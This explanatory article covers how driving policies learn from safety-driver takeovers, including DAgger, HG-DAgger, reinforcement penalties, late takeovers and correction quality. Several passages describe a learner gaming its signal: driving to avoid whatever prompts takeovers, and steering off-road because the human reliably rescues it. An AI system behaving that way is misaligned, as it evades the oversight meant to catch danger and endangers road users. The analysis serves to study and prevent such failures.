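# Learning driving policies from human safety-driver interventions

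## What a safety driver's takeover tells a learning car

When developers test a self-driving car on public roads, a safety driver usually sits behind the wheel, watches the car and can override it at any time. The override is called a takeover, and the person's driving from then until they hand back control is called a correction. A takeover prevents immediate harm. If the car's software learns from experience, the takeover also provides training data. It marks a point at which a person found the car's driving unacceptable, and the correction shows what the person did instead. Since about 2018, researchers have developed training methods that use this data. Some train the software to copy the corrections. Others use reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its behaviour to collect numerical rewards, and penalize each takeover.

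All of these methods learn from an imperfect signal. A takeover records one safety driver's judgement that something was wrong, and safety drivers sometimes act late, act needlessly or miss a problem. A car that needs fewer takeovers after training may therefore be safer, or it may have learned to drive in a way that worries the safety driver less but is just as likely to end in a crash.

### Copying recorded driving

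A policy is the learned function that turns what the car observes into steering and speed commands. During training, the policy is also called the learner. The oldest way to train one is behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. Engineers record a human driving, pair each camera image with the command the human gave at that moment, and fit the policy to predict the command from the image.

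Training a car to copy a human driver treats driving as a prediction problem like spam filtering. But a steering command changes the next camera image, while a spam filter's verdict on one message has no effect on the next. Standard learning theory assumes that the examples a system meets in use come from the same distribution as its training examples, and a car breaks that assumption as soon as it drives a little differently from the human. If it drifts half a metre towards the kerb, its camera shows a view that the careful human driver never produced, so it predicts less well and drifts further.

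Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the size of the problem. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's choice in a situation taken from the expert's own driving, and let $T$ be the number of decisions in a run. If mistakes had no after-effects, one would expect about $T\epsilon$ of them. The bound for cloning is much worse:

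$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Here $J$ is the total cost of a run, with each step costing between 0 and 1, $\pi$ is the cloned policy and $\pi^*$ the expert. The bound contains $T^2$ because the chance of a first mistake somewhere in the run is at most about $T\epsilon$, and after that mistake the policy may be in unfamiliar territory and go wrong at every remaining step, up to $T$ of them. At ten decisions a second and an error rate of one in a thousand, ten seconds of driving gives 0.1 expected mistakes by the naive count $T\epsilon$ and up to 10 by the bound. This is a worst case, but in some problems the cost does grow with the square of $T$.

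More recorded driving of the same kind does not help much. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell trained a policy to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track with no barriers, and cloning did not improve as the human supplied more laps. The laps were nearly all alike, and none showed how to get back from the edge. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) describes the same problem with a small drone in a forest. The pilot steered around trees early, so the recordings were mostly straight flight with trees to the side. The learner flew less well and ended up heading straight at a tree, closer than the pilot had ever been, and it had no example of the hard turn it needed.

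### DAgger, and labels from a person who is not driving

The remedy of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell is an algorithm named DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert first drives, and engineers fit a policy to the recording. That policy then drives, and the expert labels every situation it gets into with the action the expert would have taken there. Engineers add the labels to all the earlier data, fit a new policy to the whole, and repeat. Optionally the expert keeps part of the control in the early rounds. The policy that collects data in round $i$ is then

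$$\pi_i = \beta_i\,\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\,\hat\pi_i$$

which amounts to a weighted coin toss at each step: the expert's action with probability $\beta_i$, the learner's otherwise, with $\beta_i$ shrinking from round to round.

The data now include the situations that the learner's own mistakes create and the expert's actions for recovering from them. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one policy in the sequence has an error rate, on the situations it reaches itself, close to that of the best single policy in hindsight. The total loss then grows as $uT\epsilon$ instead of $T^2\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert drives from there on. The gain therefore depends on whether mistakes are recoverable, since $u$ is small on an empty straight road but large beside an oncoming lorry. In the kart game, with one lap of about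 1,000 examples per round, the policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never after fifteen.

DAgger needs a label for every situation, which is hard for a human expert to provide. In Ross and colleagues' drone experiments, the pilot had to hold the joystick in the correct position while the drone ignored it. Choosing between left and right was easy, but without feeling the drone respond the pilot turned too hard, and a learner that copies exaggerated turns soon flies badly. They added a line on the screen to show roughly where each command would take the drone. Reaction time was also a problem because the pilot had to respond to what the drone had just done, so they let the pilot label the video afterwards at a third of the speed. To prevent crashes, the pilot could take over or force a landing, so the data covered only situations short of a collision. Ross and colleagues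 note that DAgger's guarantee still holds if some learnable policy can stay inside that safe region.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that DAgger makes it hard for people to steer a car well. People steer by feedback, and with $\beta = 0$ their steering has no effect on the car, so they get none. With $\beta$ above zero, control switches between the person and the policy, which feels to the person like steering lag, and people who sense that they have lost control of a machine tend to overcorrect. In the paper's driving tests, DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the policy was in control more of the time. The paper hypothesizes that this happened because the human's labels got worse.

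*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) reports that labelling while the robot acts is prone to error, and that highly expressive models such as deep networks may learn about as well from ordinary demonstrations as from such labels, given enough data. Its tests used a grid world and a robot that separates objects. For driving, the data would have to include recoveries from near-accidents, which careful drivers rarely supply. Safety drivers supply them as part of the job, and Kelly and colleagues use these recoveries in their method. The safety driver takes the wheel and keeps it until the car is safe again, and only that stretch becomes training data.

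### Who decides when control changes hands

In a human-gated system, the human supervises and steps in as needed. In a robot-gated system, the software decides when to hand over control, typically when its uncertainty about the best action or its estimate of risk is high. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) is a representative robot-gated method. It hands control to the human when the situation is unlike the training data, or when it is familiar but the estimated risk of failure is high. It takes control back only when the learner's action is close to the human's and the risk has fallen below a stricter threshold, which prevents rapid switching. *BlenDAgger* (2026) also distinguishes human-gated from robot-gated systems, but it replaces the gate with a blend of the human's and the software's commands.

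With robot gating, the software decides when to request human help, so the human doesn't have to watch all the time. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) treats constant watching as the main burden of human gating, in which the human decides when to take over. One of the paper's examples shows why a car on a public road still needs a human watching. In a simulated drive, the car ahead turned suddenly and the human stepped in, but a common uncertainty measure, the spread between the outputs of several copies of the policy, had not triggered a warning. In another drive, the same measure triggered a request for help on a curve that the human thought the learner could manage. These two drives are only illustrations and don't provide an error rate. Still, software that is confidently wrong will not request help, and a safety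 driver who is watching can take over in that case.

### Reward, value and constraint

Reinforcement learning does without model answers. The software acts, receives a number after each action, and adjusts itself to collect more. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, applied it to a real car, and their choices illustrate the vocabulary. The state is the information on which the policy decides: one camera image, the car's speed and its steering angle. The action is a steering angle and a target speed. The reward was forward speed, and a run ended when the safety driver took over. The value of a state is the total reward that the policy can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

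$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor $\gamma$, which is between 0 and 1. At 0.9, the value Kendall and colleagues used, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward fifty steps ahead for about half a per cent. A takeover fifty steps ahead therefore has almost no influence on what the policy does now.

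Algorithms often estimate the value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, which is the expected discounted sum of rewards if the car takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy afterwards. They use the Bellman equation, which sets this value equal to the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of what follows, so a bad event lowers the value of the steps that led to it. Some algorithms are also off-policy, meaning that they can learn from actions the current policy did not choose, such as a human's corrections.

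One of two ways to discourage such an algorithm from causing collisions is to subtract a penalty from its reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a penalty of 100 for a collision and points out that the software may still choose the collision if it expects a larger reward in return. For example, if overtaking a slow lorry earns 3 points and carries a 2 per cent risk of a crash, the expected penalty is only 2 points, so the car overtakes.

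A constraint limits costs separately from the reward. In the standard definition, which *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) sets out, the algorithm seeks the policy with the highest expected reward $J(\pi)$ among those whose expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ is no more than a limit $d$, so extra reward cannot make up for exceeding $d$. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that a constraint can be turned into a penalised reward $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ is the cost and $\lambda$ a multiplier. The algorithm then adjusts $\lambda$ during learning according to how far the policy breaks the limit, whereas engineers must guess a fixed penalty beforehand. *CSPO* (2026) notes that large penalty coefficients can make learning noisy and the resulting policy overly conservative, which in a car could mean refusing to pull out at junctions.

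Even a constraint of this kind limits only an average over runs, and it does not protect people, as the safety driver does, while the learner is still finding out which actions are unsafe.

### The executed action and the two drivers in the data

Write $a_n$ for the learner's command, $a_h$ for the human's, and let $I$ be 1 while the human has control and 0 otherwise. The executed action, the command the car carries out, is

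$$a_{\text{exec}} = I\,a_h + (1-I)\,a_n$$

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) uses this form for a simulated car. It exactly describes the safety function of a takeover, which is to keep the learner's command from reaching the wheels. It also shows the training function, because $I$ marks where the learner's driving was unacceptable and $a_h$ gives an alternative.

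It follows that the record of a test drive comes from a mixture of two drivers. Li and colleagues write the mixture as

$$\pi_b(a\mid s) = \pi_n(a\mid s)\,\bigl(1-I(s,a)\bigr) + \pi_h(a\mid s)\,G(s)$$

where $\pi_n$ is the learner, $\pi_h$ the human, and $G(s)$ the probability that in state $s$ the learner picks an action the human rejects. Take a parked van. Seven times in ten the learner chooses a line with plenty of room, three times in ten a line that would scrape the van, and the driver overrides every scrape. The log then shows ten clean passes, seven by the software and three by the person. Nothing in it shows a scrape, and with the driver gone there would be three.

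Logs that mix the learner's driving with the safety driver's corrections show how to recover from the learner's mistakes, which ordinary recordings don't. Li and colleagues argue that this reduces the mismatch between training and actual driving that makes errors compound. But any value estimated from such a log reflects the learner and the safety driver together, not the learner alone. They warn that a learner trained to maximize these values can learn to steer off the road when it is near the edge, because the safety driver reliably takes over and drives well for a while.

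Copying only the corrections avoids that problem but leaves another. The student report *A Survey on Intervention-based Learning* points out that a learner that reproduces the human's recoveries perfectly still has no incentive to avoid situations that need them. A takeover gives the car two separate pieces of information, the correction and the fact that the driver took over, and methods differ in which they use.

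### A judgement of danger

Danger here means the chance that the car would collide or leave the road if nobody took over. A takeover can't reveal that chance because it prevents the outcome from being observed. The log records only the driver's opinion of the danger. Under Kelly and colleagues' rule, the human takes control when the car leaves a set of safe states "as judged by the human expert". They also note that the human has information that the policy lacks. A driver who sees a child behind a hedge may brake when the camera image looks just like yesterday's, and that takeover is noise to the learner.

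Some takeovers have nothing to do with danger. In tests by Kendall and colleagues, the driver sometimes ended a run because other people wanted to use the road, so the team built an undo function to keep these runs from counting against the learner. Drivers also sometimes fail to take over when there is danger, because they are tired, trust the car too much, or do not notice.

A car penalised for each takeover can therefore reduce its penalty either by driving safely or by avoiding whatever prompts drivers to take over. Kendall and colleagues concede that a car trained in their way might avoid difficult manoeuvres such as right turns in Britain. A fall in the takeover rate, measured as the share of driving time under human control or the number of takeovers per distance driven, does not show which has happened. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, make the general point that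 fewer interventions may cut costs for robots, but withholding help that the machine needs can undermine safety. The central question about these methods is whether a car trained on takeovers has learned to avoid danger or only to avoid takeovers, and how a developer or an outside assessor could tell.

The methods have moved from short supervised trials to the logs of cars in use. In 2018 Kendall and colleagues trained a car on a 250-metre stretch of road with takeovers as the only sign of failure, and Kelly and colleagues had a human correct a car as it wove between simulated obstacles. Much of the later work used simulators, including the 2022 method of Li and colleagues, which needed no reward function, and the 2025 system of Cai and colleagues, which learns to predict when a human would step in. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) replaces the human with an expert program that runs alongside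 the driving model and takes over when it detects a failure. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses 11,162 human takeover segments from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Navigation problems were the largest category in the raw logs, ahead of lane changes and obstacle avoidance. Because drivers often take over too late or unnecessarily, Ren and colleagues do not simply copy the logged driving.

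## Recording takeovers: why the driver acted, when, and how well

A test car's log initially records a takeover only as a switch from software to human control. Before an algorithm can train on it, engineers have to decide which of the software's commands were faulty and whether the driver's correction is worth copying. Those decisions depend on why the driver took over, how late, and how well they then drove.

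### Why drivers take over

A driver may take over because the car is about to hit something, or as a precaution, for instance because a cyclist ahead is wobbling and the driver would rather not find out how the software will respond. The ride may be uncomfortable, with braking so late that it alarms the people on board even though the car would have stopped in time. The car may be breaking a traffic rule when nobody is at risk, such as by rolling past a stop sign at an empty junction. A test may also have to stop for reasons unrelated to the car, the case that Kendall and colleagues' undo function handled.

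If engineers gave all of these takeovers the single label "the learner failed here", it would be correct for the near-collision and the stop sign. It would be wrong when the test stopped because someone else needed the road, since the learner was driving well, and a learner that copied the correction would learn to pull over on an empty street. For precautionary takeovers, nobody can tell whether the label is right. A single label also leaves out how serious each failure was. If a change in the learner's driving prevents two uncomfortable stops and causes one near-collision, the number of takeovers falls by one and the change counts as an improvement.

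*An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) reports drivers' own reasons for taking over. Porsche employees commuted for a week in cars whose assistance system controlled speed but not steering. After each takeover, they spoke into a phone in the car to report what they had done, in what situation, why, and what they had wanted instead. The 17 drivers with usable data made 3,335 takeovers over 4,334 kilometres, about one every 1.7 minutes, counting changes to the system's set speed with a lever. With each driver weighted equally, 53.7 per cent of takeovers came from personal preference, 27.7 per cent from traffic situations the system was not designed for, such as red lights and give-way junctions, and 12.3 per cent from wrong sensor or map data. Another 2.3 per cent were unintentional.

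Many of the preferences were for driving faster. Adjustments on straight roads made up about a quarter of all takeovers, and in most of them the driver exceeded the speed limit. If each of these takeovers carried the same penalty as a near-collision, a learner could avoid much of its total penalty by speeding.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, instead used recordings, collecting 16,446 takeover clips from 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance. In about 60 per cent of the clips the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping for a light or a sign. The researchers set these clips aside because the takeover reflected the route or a known limit of the system. When members of the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the first label, the two labels matched in 79.4 per cent of cases, a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 (0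 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A driver's reason is harder to see in a video than a turn or a lane change, so an engineer who guesses at reasons afterwards will probably label them less reliably.

Both studies observed ordinary drivers of assisted cars. Safety drivers work under instructions and watch for faults, so the proportions in a test fleet would differ, probably with fewer takeovers in order to go faster.

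### What a late takeover does to the labels

Suppose the learner issues ten commands a second and the driver needs 0.8 seconds to notice a fault and move the wheel. At step 1 the car begins to drift towards a cyclist. The drift continues through step 8, by which time a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour has covered about 11 metres, and the log records all eight steps as driving nobody objected to. By step 9 the cyclist is larger in the camera image and the learner steers away, but the driver takes the wheel at the same moment. The log therefore marks step 9, the first sensible command in the sequence, as the one the driver rejected.

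Reinforcement learning reduces this problem but does not remove it. If the penalty arrives at step 9, the Bellman equation passes part of it back to earlier steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the command that started the drift receives $0.9^8$, or 43 per cent, of the penalty, while the recovery receives all of it.

The actual delay may be longer than 0.8 seconds. Wang and Zhou cite a study in which drivers given a non-urgent request to take over needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A safety driver who is already watching the road should be much faster, but no single figure will fit every takeover. *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning* (Bi, Dhiman and colleagues, 2020) shows a simulated case in seven snapshots. The car is out of its lane in the first, and the human steps in only at the fourth.

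A takeover can be timed from the driver's first input or from the moment the assistance system switches off. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers with braking or steering that Wang and Zhou analysed, the driver's input came first. The median gap was only 0.08 seconds, less than one step at ten commands a second, but engineers should still count from the driver's first input, since the gap depends on each system's rules for switching off.

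### Putting the blame on the right steps

The simplest remedy is to mark a window of steps before the takeover as bad. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes Expert Intervention Learning as starting the bad stretch shortly before the takeover and ending it shortly before the driver hands back control. *Learning from Mistakes* keeps a separate set of pre-takeover data for a driving model that also produces text. Because no expert was driving in those seconds, the data contain written warnings about the coming problem but no driving commands.

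The right window length varies between takeovers. Eight steps would be right for the cyclist, but if the driver reacts to the next fault in 0.3 seconds, the same window marks five acceptable steps as bad. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) reports that late takeovers can significantly degrade the learned policy, and that the human then has to take over more often until a timelier correction shows how to prevent the original error. Its method tries to infer which actions in the window led to the takeover. It needs only a rough level of delay for each takeover, because people are often inaccurate when they give numbers directly.

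A window identifies bad steps but doesn't supply better commands for them. Bi and colleagues supply these with a procedure called Backtracking, which replaces every command between the learner's last sound one and the human's first with intermediate values. If the learner steers straight ahead at step 0 and the human steers 9 degrees left at step 9, linear interpolation relabels steps 1 to 8 as 1 to 8 degrees left. This produces a gentle swerve that starts when the fault began. Engineers still have to choose how far back the last sound command lies, so they still need to estimate the driver's delay. Ren and colleagues use a related idea on production cars, moving the start of the logged correction earlier.

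Engineers can also compare the learner's command with the human's if the software keeps computing the learner's command while the human drives. At step 9 the human steers 9 degrees left. Suppose the learner would have steered 7 degrees left. The small difference suggests that the learner had already begun to recover and that the fault lies earlier. If the learner would still have gone straight, step 9 would deserve its mark.

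Before the takeover there is no human command to compare with, so one has to estimate it. Wang and Zhou did this for cars closing on a vehicle ahead. They fitted a braking rule to 822 cases in which the driver kept following the same vehicle after taking over:

$$a = -3.21\,v^{0.74}\,s^{-0.22}\,\Lambda$$

Here $a$ is the acceleration the driver asks for, $v$ is the car's speed, $s$ is the gap to the vehicle ahead, and $\Lambda$ is the looming, which is the closing speed divided by the gap. The rule uses the gap and looming from about a third of a second earlier. A driver travelling at 20 metres a second, 40 metres behind another car and closing at 4 metres a second, would brake at about 1.3 metres per second squared.

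The researchers then applied the rule to the assisted driving before takeovers. They ran it for one second from the car's actual state and compared the resulting looming with what occurred. For each 0.01 per second by which the actual looming exceeded the rule's, the odds that the assistance would disengage in the next quarter of a second were about 20 per cent higher. So drivers tend to take over when the car brakes later or less than a person would. Adding this comparison to a model that already used speeds and closing rates improved prediction only slightly. The model's score for separating takeover moments from others rose from 0.756 to 0.765, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

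Another of Bi and colleagues' remedies splits the policy into two levels. The upper level predicts a sub-goal, a compressed description of the situation the car should be in $k$ steps later, and the lower level chooses the command that leads there. In training, the correct sub-goal is the situation the car actually reached $k$ steps later. The reasoning is that even when a late correction makes the immediate commands wrong, the car often still ends up in a good situation. In the cyclist example, the commands at steps 1 to 8 are all wrong, but a second or two later the car is back on a safe line, which is a good target for step 1.

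This only works if the driver has brought the car back within $k$ steps. A larger $k$ makes that more likely, but also makes it harder for the lower level to determine which command leads to the sub-goal. Bi and colleagues tried values from 1 to 15 at four steps a second, and 5 (1.25 seconds) worked best. In a simulated town with 80 other vehicles, combining sub-goals with Backtracking gave the longest times and distances without a takeover among the methods they compared. Bi and colleagues treat that measure as equivalent to how long the car could drive successfully unsupervised, which assumes that the human caught every serious fault.

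### How good the corrections are

Backtracking and comparing commands both assume the human's command is right. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, measured how often that is true. Eight people with experience operating robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot arm on three object-handling tasks while the arm was learning. They watched two camera views and could take control with a 3D mouse when the arm was failing or making too little progress. People controlled the arm for about 40,000 of the about 200,000 steps in the 24 runs.

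To grade the human's commands, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and an estimate of each action's value. By that estimate, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. The human's actions during corrections implied about 3.2 times as many steps to the goal as the best action, compared with 1.9 times for complete human demonstrations. In 30.1 per cent of the stretches under human control, the robot lost progress towards the goal.

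The figures come from a study of robot manipulation and should not be carried over to cars. The score measures speed towards a goal, while a safety driver who brakes for a pedestrian gives up speed on purpose. Most adults have far more practice with a steering wheel than with a 3D mouse. The reference policy may also give a reasonable human plan a lower score because it differs from the policy's own, for example by grasping an object from the left instead of the right. The finding still undermines the assumption that a correction is better simply because a human made it. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore give human actions a bonus during training and train the policy only weakly to copy them. They also keep the bonus from spreading back to the steps before the takeover, when the robot was failing.

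Their data also bear on the problem of delay. The quality of the robot's single action at a given moment was nearly the same whether or not the human took over. Takeovers instead followed stretches in which the robot had stopped making progress. In held-out test data, a rule based on stalled progress found 60.6 per cent of takeovers, while a rule based on single bad actions found 44.9 per cent. Even the better rule was a weak predictor, since only 17.5 per cent of the moments it flagged were actual takeovers. If driving is similar, engineers will find no single faulty command behind some takeovers. For example, a driver may lose patience with a car that has hesitated at a roundabout for ten seconds, although each decision to wait was defensible.

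For steering, the closest evidence comes from *MIND MELD*, by Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues. Participants in a driving simulator turned a wheel to show how the car should steer as it followed recorded routes, and a planning program supplied the correct steering for comparison. Some people corrected late and others early, and some turned the wheel too far and others not far enough. These habits were stable enough for software to learn them from a short set of practice drives. After training on 76 people, the system adjusted the labels of 42 new participants for their personal habits, which improved the labels by 37.6 per cent. The participants were mostly students, and as in DAgger their steering had no effect on the car while they gave labels, so the study measured labelling and not takeovers. It does suggest that part of the error in corrections is systematic and that engineers can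 remove it if they know who was driving.

Drivers also disagree about what needs correcting. In Schwager and colleagues' data, six of the 17 drivers accounted for more than 80 per cent of the takeovers made to slow down later for a lower speed limit. If engineers pool the data, the same approach to a speed-limit sign counts as a fault for those six drivers and as good driving for most of the others. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* notes that learning from corrections works well only when the human corrects consistently. Takeovers for comfort therefore probably belong in a separate category from takeovers for safety.

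A program that scored corrections on their first second would also reject many that worked. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on that vehicle when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the takeover.

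### What a takeover record should contain

Wang and Zhou's clips contain synchronized video, vehicle motion, driver inputs and the state of the assistance system for ten seconds on either side of the takeover, but viewers have to infer the driver's purpose. In Schwager and colleagues' spoken notes, drivers stated their purpose after handing back control, when they were free to talk. A usable training record combines both and adds the learner's own commands during the correction.

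| Field | Contents | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Driver, vehicle and software version | Engineers cannot estimate a driver's usual delay, or may blame a new policy for an old one's faults |
| Times | First steering or pedal input, release of control by the software, return of control | The window before the takeover starts in the wrong place |
| Surroundings | Video and sensor data from about ten seconds before the takeover until several seconds after control returns | Nobody can find where the fault began |
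| Learner's commands | Every step, including those during the correction | A recovery looks the same as a fault |
| Human's commands | Every step of the correction | There is nothing to copy or compare |
| Situation | For example a turn, a lane change, a red light or following another car | Planned manoeuvres count as failures |
| Reason | The driver's own account, with "unintentional", "outside cause" and "unknown" as possible answers | Near-collisions and matters of taste get the same label |
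| Desired behaviour | What the driver wanted the car to do | A clumsy correction becomes the target |
| Outcome | Lowest time to collision and any safety violation, including the seconds after the takeover | A correction that worked late looks like a failure |

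## Copying the driver's corrections: human-gated DAgger

HG-DAgger, the human-gated version of DAgger that Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains the policy to copy the human's commands during corrections and does not use the rest of the takeover log. Engineers do not have to write a reward function or work out which of the learner's commands caused the takeover.

### The training loop

Behavioural cloning supplies the first policy. Kelly and colleagues do not start with an untrained learner because it would end up in situations that a competent driver never meets, and corrections collected there would be of little use.

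The learner then drives while the human watches. Kelly and colleagues call the situations that the human considers safe the permitted set, $\mathcal{P}$. Nobody writes this set down, and only the human's behaviour shows where its edge lies. The gating function is 1 when the state $x_t$ at step $t$ lies outside the set and 0 when it lies inside:

$$g(x_t) = \mathbb{1}[x_t \notin \mathcal{P}]$$

The policy that drives the car in training round $i$ is therefore

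$$\pi_i(x_t) = g(x_t)\,\pi_H(x_t) + \bigl(1-g(x_t)\bigr)\,\pi_{N_i}(o_t)$$

where $\pi_H$ is the human and $\pi_{N_i}$ the learner in that round. The human responds to the full state $x_t$, while the learner has only the observation $o_t$ that its sensors provide. Unlike in DAgger, control does not switch from step to step, because the human keeps it until they choose to hand it back.

If $\xi_i$ stands for all the driving in round $i$, the new training data are

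$$\mathcal{D}_i = \{(o_t,\ \pi_H(x_t)) \mid g(x_t)=1,\ x_t\in\xi_i\}$$

Each training example pairs what the learner observed with what the human did, and only steps under human control are included. A ten-minute drive at ten commands a second has 6,000 steps. If the human takes over twelve times for five seconds each, 600 of those steps enter the dataset. Engineers add them to all the data collected so far, including the first recordings, train a new policy on the combined dataset, and start the next round.

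DAgger's guarantee assumes that every situation the learner reaches is labeled. HG-DAgger labels only the situations in which the human took over, so the guarantee does not carry over directly. Kelly and colleagues claim only that, in theory, the corrections teach the learner to return to the routes the human first demonstrated. Gao and colleagues add that even DAgger's own bounds guarantee nothing for a finite amount of data, and that corrections help only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter. Kelly and colleagues also rule the method out wherever a human cannot spot and react to danger quickly, because nothing else protects the car during training.

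Robotics teams still use this loop. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), which trains a robot hand with many joints, the system stores the last five seconds of the robot's state, and the operator can choose which point to correct from. This deals with late takeovers, but a car on a road cannot return to an earlier state.

### Doubt, and a threshold learned from takeovers

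HG-DAgger also produces an estimate of where the finished policy is likely to drive badly. Instead of one neural network, Kelly and colleagues train an ensemble, a group of networks that all learn the same task. Each receives the same observation and proposes a steering angle and a speed. Where the training data are plentiful the networks tend to agree, and where the data are thin their proposals spread apart. Doubt measures the spread:

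$$d_N(o_t) = \lVert \mathrm{diag}(C_t) \rVert_2$$

$C_t$ is the covariance matrix of the proposals, and its diagonal holds the variances of the steering angles and the speeds. Suppose three networks propose steering 2, 3 and 4 degrees to the left at 4, 4.5 and 5 metres a second. The variances are 1 and 0.25, and the doubt is $\sqrt{1^2+0.25^2}$, or about 1.03. If they proposed 8 degrees left, straight ahead and 8 degrees right at the same speeds, the doubt would be about 64.

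Kelly and colleagues expect the learner to drive poorly where its doubt is high, because it has had little practice in those places. They are also often dangerous in themselves, since a careful human avoids danger when recording.

An earlier robot-gated method, EnsembleDAgger, used the same kind of measure to decide when the learner could drive, but gave engineers no way to choose the threshold. Kelly and colleagues set it by logging the learner's doubt each time the human takes the wheel. The threshold $\tau$ is the mean of the last quarter of the log, so after 40 takeovers it is the mean of the last ten entries. Entries from early rounds come from a worse learner than the one that will eventually drive, but averaging very few entries would make the mean unreliable.

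If doubt climbs while the car drifts and the driver reacts late, the log records the higher value, and a threshold $\tau$ set this way will then mark the first part of a drift as safe.

### Weaving between parked cars

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a two-lane, one-way road with parked cars about 30 metres apart, each placed at random in the left or right lane. The learner had to weave between them. It observed seven numbers: the car's distance from the median, its heading and speed, the distances to both edges of its lane, and the distance to the next parked car in each lane.

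Cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 of the human's commands. Each then collected 2,000 more commands in each of five rounds, except that HG-DAgger collected fewer in its last round because the learner by then kept out of trouble without help. In DAgger, the human's share of control began at 85 per cent and was multiplied by 0.85 after each round, reaching about 44 per cent in the fifth.

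In simulation, the researchers tested every intermediate policy on the same eight layouts and counted collisions and road departures per metre. HG-DAgger improved faster and more steadily than cloning or DAgger.

They repeated the comparison on a real MG-GS car from the Chinese manufacturer SAIC, on a course where the road and the parked cars existed only in software. A safety driver monitored the car throughout, while a second person, who could see the simulated obstacles, supplied the training commands through an extra steering wheel and pedals. In HG-DAgger, the second person took over by turning the wheel and handed back control by pressing a button, so the policy learned from that person's takeovers, not the safety driver's.

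| Policy | Collisions | Road departures | Difference from human steering (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 6 | 0.1173 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 0.1057 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0.0834 |

The last column compares how often each policy used each steering angle with how often the human did. By this measure, HG-DAgger was 21.1 per cent closer to the human than DAgger was.

Kelly and colleagues warn that the small amount of on-vehicle data limits the statistical significance of these results, which they present only as a sign that the method deserves more real-world testing. Judging from the published rates, the cloned policy and the DAgger policy each drove only about a kilometre, over five layouts. At that distance, the difference between one collision and none could easily be luck. The simulated learning curves are better evidence, although they too come from a single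 task in which only the learner's car moved.

The doubt threshold is a simple rule, but it separated safer starting positions from riskier ones well in simulation. The researchers started the trained policy from positions below the threshold (low doubt) and above it (high doubt). To make the comparison fair, they drew both groups from the same range of conditions: speeds of 4 to 5 metres a second, headings within 15 degrees of straight, and the next parked car in each lane less than 8 metres away. From low-doubt starts, the policy had about one collision and one road departure per 1,650 metres. From high-doubt starts, it had a collision about every 130 metres and a departure about every 80, and the departures lasted 3.7 seconds, compared with 1.6 from low-doubt starts.

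For the policy trained on the real car, Kelly and colleagues drew maps of the road around the vehicle and checked whether the policy's doubt was low in free space and high where there were parked cars or off the road. Over 40 random layouts, the learned doubt threshold was close to the best possible on every measure they tried. A somewhat higher threshold marked dangerous areas as safe, and a somewhat lower one marked safe areas as dangerous. As they acknowledge, treating free space as safe overstates safety, because a car in free space may already be unable to stop before the obstacle.

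Both tests measured doubt about parked cars. In the drive that Cai and colleagues describe, the spread between networks gave no warning when the car ahead suddenly turned, which suggests that the measure is less dependable when the danger comes from another driver's decision. Kelly and colleagues used doubt to assess the finished policy and proposed, as future work, using it to trigger a switch to a more cautious controller.

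### What copying corrections rewards

HG-DAgger has no reward function, but its training objective still favours some behaviour over the rest. Cai and colleagues train policies on corrections in the same way and write the objective, in the notation used here, as

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(o,a_h)\sim\mathcal{D}}\ \lVert \pi(o)-a_h\rVert^2$$

The training objective scores a policy on how closely it matches the human's command in each recorded situation, from both the initial demonstrations and the corrections. It has no term for collisions or takeovers. Every time step of a correction counts equally, whether the correction prevented a crash or smoothed an uncomfortable bend, so a long, gentle correction outweighs a short, urgent one.

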